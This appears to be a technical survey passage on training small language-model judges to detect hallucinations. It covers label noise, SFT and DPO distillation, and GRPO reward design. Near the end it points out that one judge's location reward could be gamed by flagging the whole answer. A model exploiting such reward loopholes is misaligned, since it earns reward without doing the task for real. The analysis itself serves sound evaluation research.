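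Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, marked the problems. They labelled hallucinations "unwanted", "benign" if they added something true or sensible, or "questionable" if readers might disagree about them. When the annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It improved greatly after discussion, but remained low for the benign and questionable labels.

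When Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable cases as hallucinations, no detector did well:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 55.0% |
| TrueTeacher | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 50.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.9% |

The five detectors used in the selection were almost certain to score low, because if they split three to two on a summary, either two or three of them are wrong. The results for MiniCheck and GPT-4-Turbo are more informative, since neither was used in the selection. Bao and colleagues caution that the rankings apply only to hard summaries, so the near tie between MiniCheck and GPT-4o is not evidence that they are equally good on ordinary text.

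Large models later scored higher on such cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that with a prompting method called FaithJudge, GPT-4o reached 79.5% on FaithBench and o3-mini 84.0%, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached 71.9%. That version of the dataset has 75 articles instead of 66, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the difference is too large for the change in dataset to explain much of it.

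### What noise does to a two-point gap

Wrong labels limit the score that any judge can reach. If 6.7% of labels are wrong, a perfect judge will score 93.3%. The effect on comparisons depends on how each judge handles the mislabelled claims. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels, $a$ a judge's true accuracy, and $q$ the share of mislabelled claims on which the judge is actually right. The benchmark counts those as errors and counts the judge's mistakes on the other mislabelled claims as correct, so

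$$\text{measured accuracy} = a - e(2q - 1)$$

and the measured gap between judges A and B is

$$(a_A - a_B) - 2e(q_A - q_B)$$

If both judges are as accurate on mislabelled claims as on the rest, the noise does little harm. With 6.7% wrong labels, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to about 1.7. But the gap disappears if A is right on 15 percentage points more of the mislabelled claims than B, and a larger difference reverses it:

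| Judge | True accuracy | Right on mislabelled claims | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 90% | 80.6% |
| B | 84% | 55% | 83.3% |

A fine-tuned judge can learn the labellers' mistakes. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, rechecked 640 examples from four factual-consistency datasets. Large and small language models flagged the labels they disagreed with, and two experts then judged those examples without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts. Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

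A DeBERTa judge trained on other examples from the same datasets ranked second of nine models on the original labels, with an AUC of 0.84. With corrected labels, its AUC fell to 0.80 and it ranked eighth, while GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, putting it first. However, a DeBERTa judge trained on entailment first and then on the same examples fell only from first to second, so the corrections aren't evidence against small judges in general. Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the labels that their models disputed, which again favours large models.

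Chen and colleagues measured the effect directly by adding noise to the carefully checked labels of TRIVIA+. With the clean labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 74.9% accurate and the fine-tuned Mistral judge 72.7%, a gap of 2.2 points. They then changed about 15% of the labels in different ways:

| Test labels | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fine-tuned Mistral, 7 billion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.9% | 72.7% | 2.2 |
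| One or more annotators' dissenting labels | 72.4% | 71.6% | 0.8 |
| Randomly chosen dissenting labels | 70.7% | 66.5% | 4.2 |
| Random flips | 66.4% | 60.5% | 5.9 |

By the formula above, random flips should have reduced the gap to about 1.5 points. It grew instead, possibly because Chen and colleagues chose the Mistral judge's threshold to maximise F1, so noisy labels could shift the threshold as well as the score.

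Labels from a language model distorted the results much more. Chen and colleagues had a large model label the test set, and 74.9% of its labels were correct. Against those labels, a large judge with worked examples in its prompt scored 93.0%, although its true accuracy was 73.8%. The fine-tuned judge scored 68.5%, about 4 points below its true accuracy. The model's labels thus widened the gap between the two judges from about 1 point to more than 24.

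## May 2026: a 0.6-billion-parameter judge trained in two phases

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues published a judge with only 0.6 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. They started from Qwen3-0.6B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it with SFT followed by DPO. They measured its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact and FacTax-Benchmark before training, after SFT and after DPO. This is the clearest test so far of what DPO adds to SFT when training a model to check claims against documents.

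### A reading test for claims

The method starts by prompting a larger model with each check framed as a true/false question in a reading-comprehension test. The prompt includes instructions to find the relevant part of the text, then compare the statement with it. Language teachers, particularly those who teach second-language learners, have much the same routine for such questions.

The model first splits the claim into atomic facts. It then checks each fact in a separate call, with the whole document in the prompt, and the claim passes only if all its facts pass. Each check applies four criteria in order:

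1. Does the document mention the subject and the object of the fact?
2. Can the model verify the details given about them? If a detail is wrong, the model stops and answers "no". If the document doesn't mention it, the model keeps the question open.
3. Does the document state the relationship between the subject and the object?
4. If anything is still missing, can the model infer it from what the document does state?

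Ye and colleagues use the example claim "Vapour can change into ice". The subject is vapour, the object is ice, and the relationship is that one can change into the other. Suppose a science text states that vapour condenses into water and that water freezes into ice. The text mentions both vapour and ice, and the claim adds no details that could be wrong, such as a temperature. No sentence states the relationship, but the model can infer it from these two changes, so it accepts the claim, which a judge that accepted only stated relationships would wrongly reject.

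The order matters because a contradiction is enough to decide the verdict, while an omission may not be. If the text contradicted the claim's freezing point, the model could stop without considering any inferences.

In one benchmark example, the claim is that a Beatles album sleeve designed by Sir Peter Blake topped a list of the most valuable rare records. The model splits this into two atomic facts: Blake designed a Beatles sleeve, and the sleeve topped the list. For the first, it finds the sentence about Blake's original *Sgt Pepper* collage and answers "yes". But according to the article, the record that topped the list had an altered collage, with record-company executives in place of the Beatles. Neither fact covers whether Blake designed the altered version, so splitting the claim removed a question that a careful reader might raise.

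### One teacher, two students

The teacher is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The judge consists of two student models with 0.6 billion parameters each. Ye and colleagues trained one to split claims and the other to check the resulting facts.

The training material comes from the development splits of the two benchmarks, the portions set aside for building and adjusting judges. LLM-AggreFact supplied 29,320 claims and FacTax-Benchmark 1,236. A language model also rewrote claims to break particular criteria, by replacing the subject or object, changing or adding details, or changing or negating the verb. The developer knows which part of a rewritten claim is wrong, whereas the benchmark labels apply only to whole claims.

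The splitting student learned from 69,948 examples, with an average of three atomic facts per claim. Ye and colleagues compared its lists of facts with reference lists using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. Training raised the student's ROUGE-L score on LLM-AggreFact from 54.0 to 84.3. Having the teacher do the splitting instead would raise the finished judge's balanced accuracy by only 0.1 points on LLM-AggreFact and 0.8 on FacTax-Benchmark. Most of the judge's remaining errors must therefore come from checking the facts.

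The checking student went through two phases:

1. In SFT, it learned to reproduce rationales from the teacher, with 32,461 training examples and a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-4}$. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters.
2. In DPO, it learned from cases that it had judged wrongly and the teacher had judged correctly. The teacher's rationale was the chosen output and the student's own was the rejected one. The learning rate was $1 \times 10^{-7}$, a thousand times lower.

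Each phase lasted at most three passes through the data and ended early if the results stopped improving. Ye and colleagues chose a much lower learning rate for DPO because SFT had already taught the student the format and the routine. They wanted to correct the content of its reasoning without changing either.

Halu-J's developers had also trained their judge on its own mistakes, but they could only use claims that it got right at least once in 30 attempts. When a teacher supplies the chosen output, the student can also learn from claims it always gets wrong, though not from those the teacher gets wrong.

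The two outputs in a pair come from different models, so the student could in principle learn to favour the teacher's style rather than its reasoning. This is less of a concern here than with HalluGuard because SFT had already taught the student to write like its teacher. HalluGuard's rejected outputs came from an untrained model.

### What each phase added

The table gives balanced accuracy on both benchmarks. All the classifiers use a fixed threshold.

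| Judge | Parameters | LLM-AggreFact | FacTax-Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 0.6 billion | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| After SFT | 0.6 billion | 71.3% | 67.2% |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.6 billion | 73.6% | 72.6% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 0.8 billion | 75.0% | 66.9% |
| FactCG | 0.4 billion | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 4 billion | 75.6% | 73.0% |
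| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Unpublished | 75.9% | 75.3% |
| The teacher, prompt only | 30 billion | 76.3% | 78.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% | 71.4% |

The paper's main results table lists the SFT-only student's score on FacTax-Benchmark as 64.8%. That must be a mistake, because the nine dataset scores in the same row average 67.2%, which is also the score in the paper's ablation study (tests that remove one component at a time). The wrong figure would make DPO appear to add 7.8 points instead of 5.4.

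Most of the improvement came from SFT, which closed three quarters of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher on LLM-AggreFact and half of the gap on FacTax-Benchmark. DPO then closed about another eighth of the gap on LLM-AggreFact and about another quarter on FacTax-Benchmark.

The gain from SFT depends heavily on how the untrained model is tested. Qwen3-0.6B scored 35.0% in *HalluGuard*, which required a strict output format. Resect Research Labs' *Veritas-0.6B-Fact-Checker-Non-Thinking-1.0* (2026) describes another judge built on the same model, and its figures imply that the untrained model scores about 64.9% when it answers without reasoning first. From that baseline, the two phases together added about 9 points on LLM-AggreFact instead of 17. Much of what SFT taught the student was probably how to follow the procedure and finish with a usable verdict.

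The gain from DPO is easier to interpret, because the student could already do the task. On LLM-AggreFact, its score rose on nine of the eleven datasets, stayed the same on ExpertQA and fell by 0.3 points on REVEAL. The biggest increases were 5.1 points on ClaimVerify and 4.7 on AggreFact-CNN, where scores are noisy. On FacTax-Benchmark, all nine scores rose, SummEval by 19 points and the other eight by an average of 3.7.

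This is good evidence that the second phase helped, but not that the contrast between right and wrong rationales was the reason. DPO also gave the student more training on cases it found difficult, using the teacher's correct rationales. To separate the two effects, Ye and colleagues would have needed a version trained with SFT on only those correct rationales.

The finished student trails the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck judge by 7.3 points on LFQA and 4.9 on TofuEval-MediaS, and these two datasets account for most of its overall deficit. The teacher also does worse than MiniCheck on both, and the student is within two points of the teacher, so imitating this teacher more closely would help little. The prompted 4-billion-parameter model scores higher than the teacher on both datasets, with 82.4% against 79.0% on LFQA, so its rationales might have been better training data for those documents.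 Ye and colleagues suggest mixing rationales from several teachers but didn't try it.

### A loss without a reference model

The DPO formula in the paper omits the reference model, a frozen copy of the model before DPO training that the standard loss uses as a baseline. The formula may just be abbreviated, since standard DPO software supplies a reference model by default. If it is literal, though, the training was rather different from DPO.

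Suppose that after SFT, the student gives its own wrong rationale a log-probability of −60 and the teacher's correct one −80. With a reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin starts at 0, because nothing has changed yet, and the pair's weight is 0.5. Without one, the margin is

$$0.1 \times (-80 - (-60)) = -2$$

and the weight is 0.88. The pair keeps a weight above 0.5 until the student finds the teacher's rationale as likely as its own. Length also matters more, because a long rationale usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, however sound it is. A reference model cancels much of this difference.

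The loss would also no longer penalize the student for moving away from the SFT model, leaving only the tiny learning rate and early stopping to keep it close. The paper doesn't report $\beta$ or the number of preference pairs either, so other researchers could not repeat the second phase from its description alone.

### Training on the benchmarks' own material

The student was trained on claims from the same datasets later used to test it, though the test claims are separate. For four of the datasets, including ExpertQA and LFQA, *MiniCheck* split the material so that answers to the same question never appear in both parts. But the two parts share the same kinds of document, the same answering systems and the same labelling rules.

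Ye and colleagues write that they follow earlier work in training on the development split, and they cite *MiniCheck*. That paper is a doubtful precedent because it describes its training data as synthetic examples from GPT-4 plus ANLI pairs, and it avoids using the development split even to choose a threshold.

To find out how much this familiar material helped, Ye and colleagues repeated SFT without the examples derived from one benchmark or the other:

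| Training data for SFT | LLM-AggreFact | FacTax-Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| From both benchmarks | 71.3% | 67.2% |
| Without FacTax-Benchmark | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| Without LLM-AggreFact | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| No training | 56.3% | 56.6% |

When trained without LLM-AggreFact examples, the student gained only 5.8 points on that benchmark, instead of 15. Ye and colleagues conclude that the student generalises less well than a large model and needs varied training examples. But a smaller training set could also explain the drop. LLM-AggreFact's development split is 24 times as large as FacTax-Benchmark's, so this version of the student probably had far fewer examples overall.

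Removing the FacTax-Benchmark examples lowered the score on FacTax-Benchmark by 3.0 points and, more surprisingly, lowered the score on LLM-AggreFact by 4.6. The two benchmarks share news articles, but that can't explain the whole drop on LLM-AggreFact, because the scores on its two news datasets would each have had to fall by about 25 points to account for it. The student may have learned something from the examples built from summaries that it did not learn from the much larger set, though the paper doesn't explain the result.

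None of these tests includes DPO, so nobody knows how the finished judge would do on a benchmark it hadn't trained on. This weakens its comparison with other small judges. MiniCheck was trained on ANLI pairs and a smaller number of synthetic examples, and HalluGuard on synthetic claims, yet they scored 75.0% and 75.7% on LLM-AggreFact. The student trails them by one or two points, and the gap would probably be larger on documents unfamiliar to all three.

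On FacTax-Benchmark, the student scored 72.6%, well ahead of the small classifiers, but it had trained on the development split while they had to use a fixed threshold. When Ye and colleagues tuned the threshold of the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck judge, its score rose from 66.9% to 74.8%, above the student's. FactCG rose from 67.0% to 71.0%. They maintain that tuning doesn't affect their overall conclusions, but it does overturn the claim that the student beats every judge under 1 billion parameters on this benchmark.

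A user with no labelled examples couldn't tune a threshold, but couldn't have trained this student on their own kind of document either.

### What the prompt contributes

Ye and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt and tested the effect on the 4- and 30-billion-parameter models, but not on the student. In the table, "finding evidence" means the first three criteria, with the model not allowed to make inferences. "Inference" means the fourth criterion alone.

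| Prompt | LLM-AggreFact, 4 billion | LLM-AggreFact, 30 billion | FacTax, 4 billion | FacTax, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.6% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| Finding evidence only | 73.4% | 75.9% | 72.4% | 76.0% |
| Inference only | 74.5% | 73.2% | 71.9% | 76.2% |
| No criteria | 73.1% | 75.9% | 71.6% | 76.5% |
| No splitting | 74.6% | 76.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| No criteria or splitting | 72.1% | 74.7% | 69.4% | 74.8% |
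| Splitting and checking in one call | 73.7% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.3% |

The smaller model improved with either half of the criteria, but the larger one did no better with one half than with none. On LLM-AggreFact, the instruction to infer lowered the larger model's score by 2.7 points without the instructions to find evidence. A model that looks for possible inferences before finding the relevant passage may well accept too many claims, although the scores don't show which kind of error increased.

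Splitting claims raised balanced accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. *MiniCheck* had advised against splitting after finding no consistent benefit, but the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. On LLM-AggreFact, splitting raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 76.0% to 76.3%. In *MiniCheck*, it raised GPT-4's from 75.3% to 75.6%, also a gain of 0.3 points. The new results are better evidence that splitting helps consistently than that it helps much, and a gain of 0.3 points hardly justifies running about three checks per claim instead of one.

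The largest gain from splitting was on FacTax-Benchmark, where claims are about twice as long as in LLM-AggreFact. Longer claims contain more statements that a judge can miss, which could explain the larger gain. But the 4-billion-parameter model gained slightly less on FacTax-Benchmark than on LLM-AggreFact, so longer claims don't reliably lead to larger gains.

With both steps combined in one call to save money, the 30-billion-parameter model did worse on both benchmarks than with a plain question about the whole claim. Ye and colleagues think a long output containing both steps distracts the model from the information it needs for each one.

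They also had ChatGPT and Gemini reword the criteria. Scores on LLM-AggreFact changed by at most 0.5 points. On FacTax-Benchmark, the 30-billion-parameter model improved from 78.0% to 79.4% with ChatGPT's wording. The method doesn't depend on exact phrasing, but the 1.4-point gain is about as large as several of the effects in the table.

The judge reads each document without splitting it into chunks. Ye and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by document length and found that the longest documents didn't consistently produce the lowest scores. However, the documents are short, averaging 395 tokens in FacTax-Benchmark and 559 in LLM-AggreFact, so these results provide little evidence of how the judge would perform on contracts or long reports.

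### Longer reasoning, lower scores

Qwen3 also comes in "thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. Ye and colleagues gave them the same prompt:

| Model and benchmark | Tokens, standard | Tokens, thinking | Score, standard | Score, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, LLM-AggreFact | 2,133 | 17,025 | 75.6% | 73.1% |
| 30 billion, LLM-AggreFact | 1,024 | 5,782 | 76.3% | 74.5% |
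| 4 billion, FacTax-Benchmark | 2,804 | 27,002 | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| 30 billion, FacTax-Benchmark | 1,152 | 10,925 | 78.0% | 73.4% |

The standard versions used 82% to 90% fewer tokens than the thinking versions and scored higher every time. A short routine with defined steps was evidently enough for these claims. But Qwen's standard and thinking versions were trained differently, so reasoning length may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

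*HalluGuard* tested something different, although its result seems to conflict with this one. Its judge lost 8.1 points when it skipped its reasoning. Without that reasoning, it gave its verdict immediately, whereas the standard Qwen models still worked through the criteria before answering. Long reasoning doesn't always do harm. In the same paper, Qwen3-32B scored 77.6% on LLM-AggreFact in thinking mode with a different prompt, higher than any of the Qwen models here. But it uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, so it needs much more compute than the teacher.

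The 4-billion-parameter model takes more than twice as much computation as the 30-billion-parameter one to generate its answers on LLM-AggreFact. It wrote about twice as many tokens, and the larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. The smaller model also scored slightly lower, but it needs much less memory.

### Overly strict verdicts

Ye and colleagues read through wrong verdicts and found that the model was sometimes too strict, mostly when judging whether the document stated or implied a relationship. In one case, the claim was that a steel company's Speciality Steels division "is based in Rotherham". According to the document, the division had factories in Rotherham and Stocksbridge. The model's rationale was that "based" could imply a headquarters, which the document didn't confirm. Its verdict was "no", but the benchmark label was "supported".

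A user can read this rationale and overrule the verdict within seconds. The rationale is also reasonable, and some readers would agree with the model. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) found that at least 6% of the labels in AggreFact, which supplies news summaries to both benchmarks, were wrong. The check covered only cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the label, so it would have missed wrong labels that GPT-4 agreed with. Some of the judge's apparent strictness may therefore come from wrong labels.

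The training data could also have made the student stricter. Only 33.7% of its SFT examples were supported, compared with 75.7% of the claims in LLM-AggreFact's development split and 64.2% in FacTax-Benchmark's. Training on mostly unsupported facts may make a model more likely to label new ones unsupported. Ye and colleagues did not test a different mix. They also don't specify whether the teacher or the student wrote the rationale about Rotherham.

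Strictness on single facts also makes the judge more likely to reject a claim the more facts it contains, but the published scores don't measure how often this causes a false alarm. As a rough guide, about 78% of LLM-AggreFact's test claims are supported. If the student were right on 73.6% of both supported and unsupported claims, about 56% of its warnings would be false alarms. The share would be higher if it tends to be strict.

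A few examples are also not enough to establish the quality of the rationales. In *HalluGuard*, GPT-4o rated justifications from several models for factual consistency on a scale of 1 to 5. The untrained Qwen3-0.6B averaged 3.58, compared with 4.47 for Qwen3-32B. Ye and colleagues started from the same 0.6B model but did not measure how much training improved its rationales.

### Firsts and old rivals

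Ye and colleagues present their judge as the first small one to give reasoning with its verdicts. This may be true below 1 billion parameters, but several somewhat larger judges gave reasoning earlier. Lynx's 8-billion-parameter version and Halu-J date from 2024, and HalluGuard from October 2025. Granite Guardian 3.3, an 8-billion-parameter judge from IBM, can also write out its reasoning and scores 76.5% on LLM-AggreFact.

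The comparison with GPT-4o is weak for two reasons. The version tested dates from May 2024, two years before the paper, and proprietary models have improved greatly since. It also judged LLM-AggreFact's claims from a plain question, without splitting them or using criteria. Under similar conditions, the teacher scored 74.7%, 1.2 points below GPT-4o, and it led by 0.4 points only when it used the full method. On FacTax-Benchmark, GPT-4o used the prompt designed by Xu and colleagues, which lists types of error to look for, and still trailed the teacher by 2.7 points. A fair test would have given the same reading routine to GPT-4o or, better, to a current model.

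The teacher's second place on LLM-AggreFact depends on which rivals the paper includes, even among models available by 2025. Besides Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, *HalluGuard* lists Qwen3-32B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Granite Guardian 3.3 and Mistral Large 2 above the teacher, with scores from 76.5% to 77.6%.

For a developer, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without fine-tuning is a more relevant comparison. It scored 2 points higher than the student on LLM-AggreFact and 0.4 points higher on FacTax-Benchmark. On LLM-AggreFact, it also scored within 0.1 points of HalluGuard, a model of the same size that went through a long training process. Fine-tuning the 0.6-billion-parameter model therefore makes most sense where memory is very limited, or where a developer has so many claims to check that the lower cost per token matters.

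Simple classifiers need even less computation. MiniCheck's 770-million-parameter judge reads the document once for each claim and returns a score. The two students write a list of atomic facts, then reread the document and write a rationale for each fact. Although each student has slightly fewer parameters than MiniCheck's judge, together they need several times as much computation per claim, but they also give the user an explanation.

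A small generative model can also judge claims without explaining its verdicts. Resect Research Labs, a small AI developer, released a fact checker of this kind, built on Qwen3-0.6B, two weeks before the paper appeared. According to the model card for its larger sibling, *Veritas-8B-Fact-Checker-Non-Thinking-1.0*, that judge generates a single token, from which the probability of "supported" is taken. The smaller version scores 72.3% on LLM-AggreFact, after what Resect Research Labs describes as proprietary reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. With its rationales, splitting and two training phases, the student scores only 1.3 points higher.

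## 2026: rewarding correct verdicts with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each output the judge writes, whereas preference training needs a better and a worse output for every claim. In factuality judging, a program can compare the verdict with the known label and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Essays and chat replies have no such answer key, so developers usually train a separate reward model to score them. Researchers call training with program-checked rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It had already worked well in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

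### Grading verdicts in groups

Most of these judges use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The judge rules on the same claim $G$ times, with enough randomness for its outputs to vary, and a rule gives each output a reward $R_i$. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, give the standard formula for an output's advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

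$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G) + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a judge rules four times on the airline summary, and only the first verdict is the right one, "unsupported". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantages are

$$A_1 = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} = 1.73, \qquad A_2 = A_3 = A_4 = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} = -0.58$$

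Training makes the first output more likely and the other three less likely. If three of the four verdicts were right, each right one would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the rarer outcome always gets the larger weight.

The full objective limits how far one group of outputs can move the model:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(w_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_i, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

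Here $w_i$ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. With $\delta$ at 0.2, the first output stops contributing once it is 20% more likely than it was. The KL term penalizes drift from a reference model, the same penalty used in reinforcement learning before DPO.

When all the verdicts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that claim. If a judge is right 90% of the time on a claim, all eight verdicts will be right in 43% of groups (0.9⁸). If it is right only 5% of the time, all eight will be wrong in 66% of groups. Larger groups help with hard claims but, as Dong and colleagues point out, use more computation on easy ones.

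DPO trains on stored pairs, which can become outdated because the judge may stop making some of the mistakes in them early in training. GRPO always samples outputs from the current judge, but this takes more compute. One training run described below makes two passes over 16,714 claims with seven outputs per claim, so the judge has to write about 234,000 rationales.

Like DPO on pairs sorted by verdict, GRPO can reinforce a bad rationale that happens to reach the right verdict. A developer can filter DPO pairs before training, as Atla did. With GRPO, the model generates its outputs during training, so any check on the rationale has to be part of the automatic reward.

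### A reward for useful explanations

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, built such a check. Their 8-billion-parameter judge, based on Llama 3.1, writes its reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, then its verdict. It can earn three rewards of 1 point each:

- The verdict matches the label.
- An untrained Llama 3.1 model of the same size reaches the right verdict after reading the document, the claim and the explanation.
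- The output follows the required format.

The second reward favours explanations that help a weaker model. It doesn't guarantee that the explanations are sound, because one that gives the right verdict for a false reason may persuade the weaker model just as well.

Before reinforcement learning, Si and colleagues trained the judge by SFT on the public examples behind *MiniCheck*, with rationales from DeepSeek-V3.2. They kept 11,929 of the 35,554 examples. The largest cut removed 14,258 examples where DeepSeek's verdict disagreed with the label. This 40% disagreement rate is high for a teacher that does well on the benchmark, but some claims were difficult by design, and some labels were probably wrong, since people had agreed with only about 80% of MiniCheck's synthetic labels. Of the other two filters, one kept an example only if its rationale made the untrained model more confident in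 the right label, and the other only if showing the example to that model helped it judge a varied set of other claims.

The reinforcement learning stage used the 16,714 claims with longer chains of evidence from *FactCG*. Si and colleagues didn't filter these claims, so any wrong labels would have produced wrong rewards.

The judge was tested on examples from LLM-AggreFact and Hover, with labels corrected by Seo and colleagues. The scores below are macro F1. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations that accompanied correct verdicts.

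| Version | Macro F1 | Explanation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 56.3 | 71.9 |
| SFT only | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| Both, without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Both, with all three rewards | 86.4 | 90.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 3.8 points to FaithLens's score after supervised fine-tuning, and the explanation reward accounted for 0.7 of them. That reward had a much larger effect on the explanations than on the verdicts. In a comparison of 120 explanations, people found FaithLens's more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, though they slightly preferred GPT-4o's for readability.

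Part of the 3.8 points may come from the new claims, since the second stage had more examples than the first and its examples required more reasoning steps. In the ablation, a model trained by SFT on all 52,268 unfiltered claims scored 79.1, so adding the claims was not enough by itself, but that model was trained without rationales. A closer control would have been SFT on good rationales for the same 16,714 claims.

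The 30-point gain over the untrained model is less informative. Seo and colleagues had measured the same Llama model at 67.2 on a largely overlapping set of claims, so the low starting score is probably partly due to the prompt or the scoring. Training raised the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 from 73.3 to 83.4, and the 7-billion-parameter version from 73.9 to 84.9.

FaithLens also scored 0.3 points above GPT-5.2, on a benchmark of fewer than 1,600 claims. A lead that small could easily be chance.

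### HDM-4B-RL

In January 2026, *From Detection to Diagnosis* introduced HDM-4B-RL, a 4-billion-parameter judge built on Qwen3-4B. Its developers skipped SFT and went straight to reinforcement learning because they feared SFT would damage the model's ability to work both with and without long reasoning. The judge returns a verdict of "pass" or "fail", an explanation, a list of the hallucinated passages, and a corrected answer.

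The training data started from 4,500 Wikipedia articles:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote tasks about the articles, including summaries, logic problems and mathematics, and Qwen3-32B answered them.
2. The pipeline altered the material. It added distracting text to the source or deleted a fact the answer needed, changed a detail in the answer (a "red rose" became a "pink rose"), or corrupted one step in a chain of reasoning.
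3. Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, Lynx and MiniCheck-7B judged the results, and their combined verdicts settled the labels.

This produced 18,453 examples, about a third of them with hallucinations. One alteration replaced exact figures with vague ones, such as "3,900 people" with "nearly 4,000 people". The paper describes the result as not strictly faithful to the source, although many readers would accept it. If such examples were labeled as hallucinations, training on them may have made the judge too strict.

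The reward gives a weight of 1 to the report's structure, 0.5 to the verdict and 0.5 to the location of the errors. The larger weight on structure has no effect once every report in a group is well formed, because GRPO only compares outputs within a group. The reports then all receive the same structure reward, which cancels out when the group's average is subtracted.

The location reward has a more serious weakness. For each sentence the judge lists, the reward adds a score for overlap with a sentence that is actually wrong, then divides the total by the number of wrong sentences. It deducts nothing for listing correct sentences, so a judge could get the full reward by listing the entire answer.

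The table gives macro F1 on the six parts of HaluBench, with all the Qwen models in reasoning mode.

| Judge | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Finance | DROP | COVID-19 | PubMed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 75.2 | 61.3 | 83.0 | 76.2 | 87.6 | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| HDM-4B-RL | 84.0 | 68.5 | 84.5 | 74.4 | 92.5 | 77.8 | 80.3 |
| Lynx, 8 billion | 87.0 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 64.8 | 97.7 | 88.4 | 78.7 |
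| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 90.8 | 88.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6 | 69.4 | 86.6 | 80.1 | 93.0 | 87.1 | 82.3 |
| o4-mini | 83.2 | 71.9 | 88.9 | 76.3 | 94.2 | 86.0 | 83.4 |

The paper's average also includes SummEval, a set of news summaries that isn't part of HaluBench. HDM-4B-RL leads Lynx by 2.4 points on that average and by 1.6 on HaluBench alone. The abstract says HDM-4B-RL beats earlier detection models on HaluEval, but Lynx scores three points higher there.

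Reinforcement learning raised the mean by 3.5 points, mostly through gains on HaluEval and RAGTruth, and slightly lowered the score on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic. HDM-4B-RL's biggest leads over Lynx are on DROP and the finance questions, but the untrained Qwen3-4B was already about 9 to 11 points ahead there, so those leads come from the newer model's reasoning rather than from the reward.

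The evidence for the rest of the report is weaker. HDM-4B-RL flagged 92.3% of 285 summaries that all contained errors, but a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Only 48.5% of the passages it listed were exact quotations from the summary, so a program often couldn't have found them to highlight for a user.

### Training a judge against a generator

A fixed set of errors becomes less useful as the judge learns to catch them. Yang, Liang and colleagues addressed this in *Hallucination Self-Play* (July 2026) by training two copies of the same small model. One copy, the generator, writes answers that the passages don't support, and the other, the detector, judges them. Each trains in turn by GRPO while the other is frozen.

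The generator receives a question with its passages from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several documents. The frozen detector then judges each invented answer ten times. If the detector catches the error in a share $r$ of those attempts, the generator's reward is $1 - r$, so an error caught three times out of ten gives a reward of 0.7. If the detector never catches the error, the reward is zero, because the detector couldn't learn from it.

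The generator can most easily avoid being caught by writing a correct answer, so Yang and colleagues reward it only if its response leaves out the known correct answer or names something found in neither the question nor the passages. They also had to penalise evasion. For example, one question asks when the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy died. An evasive response says that William Crookes was a prominent chemist of the mid-19th century, which invents nothing but doesn't say when he died.

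These checks also determine the labels. Invented answers that pass them are labeled hallucinated. For supported examples, the original model answers the question faithfully, and the program keeps the answers that agree with HotpotQA's answers. The detector then trains on a balanced mixture of hallucinated and supported examples and receives a reward for correct verdicts.

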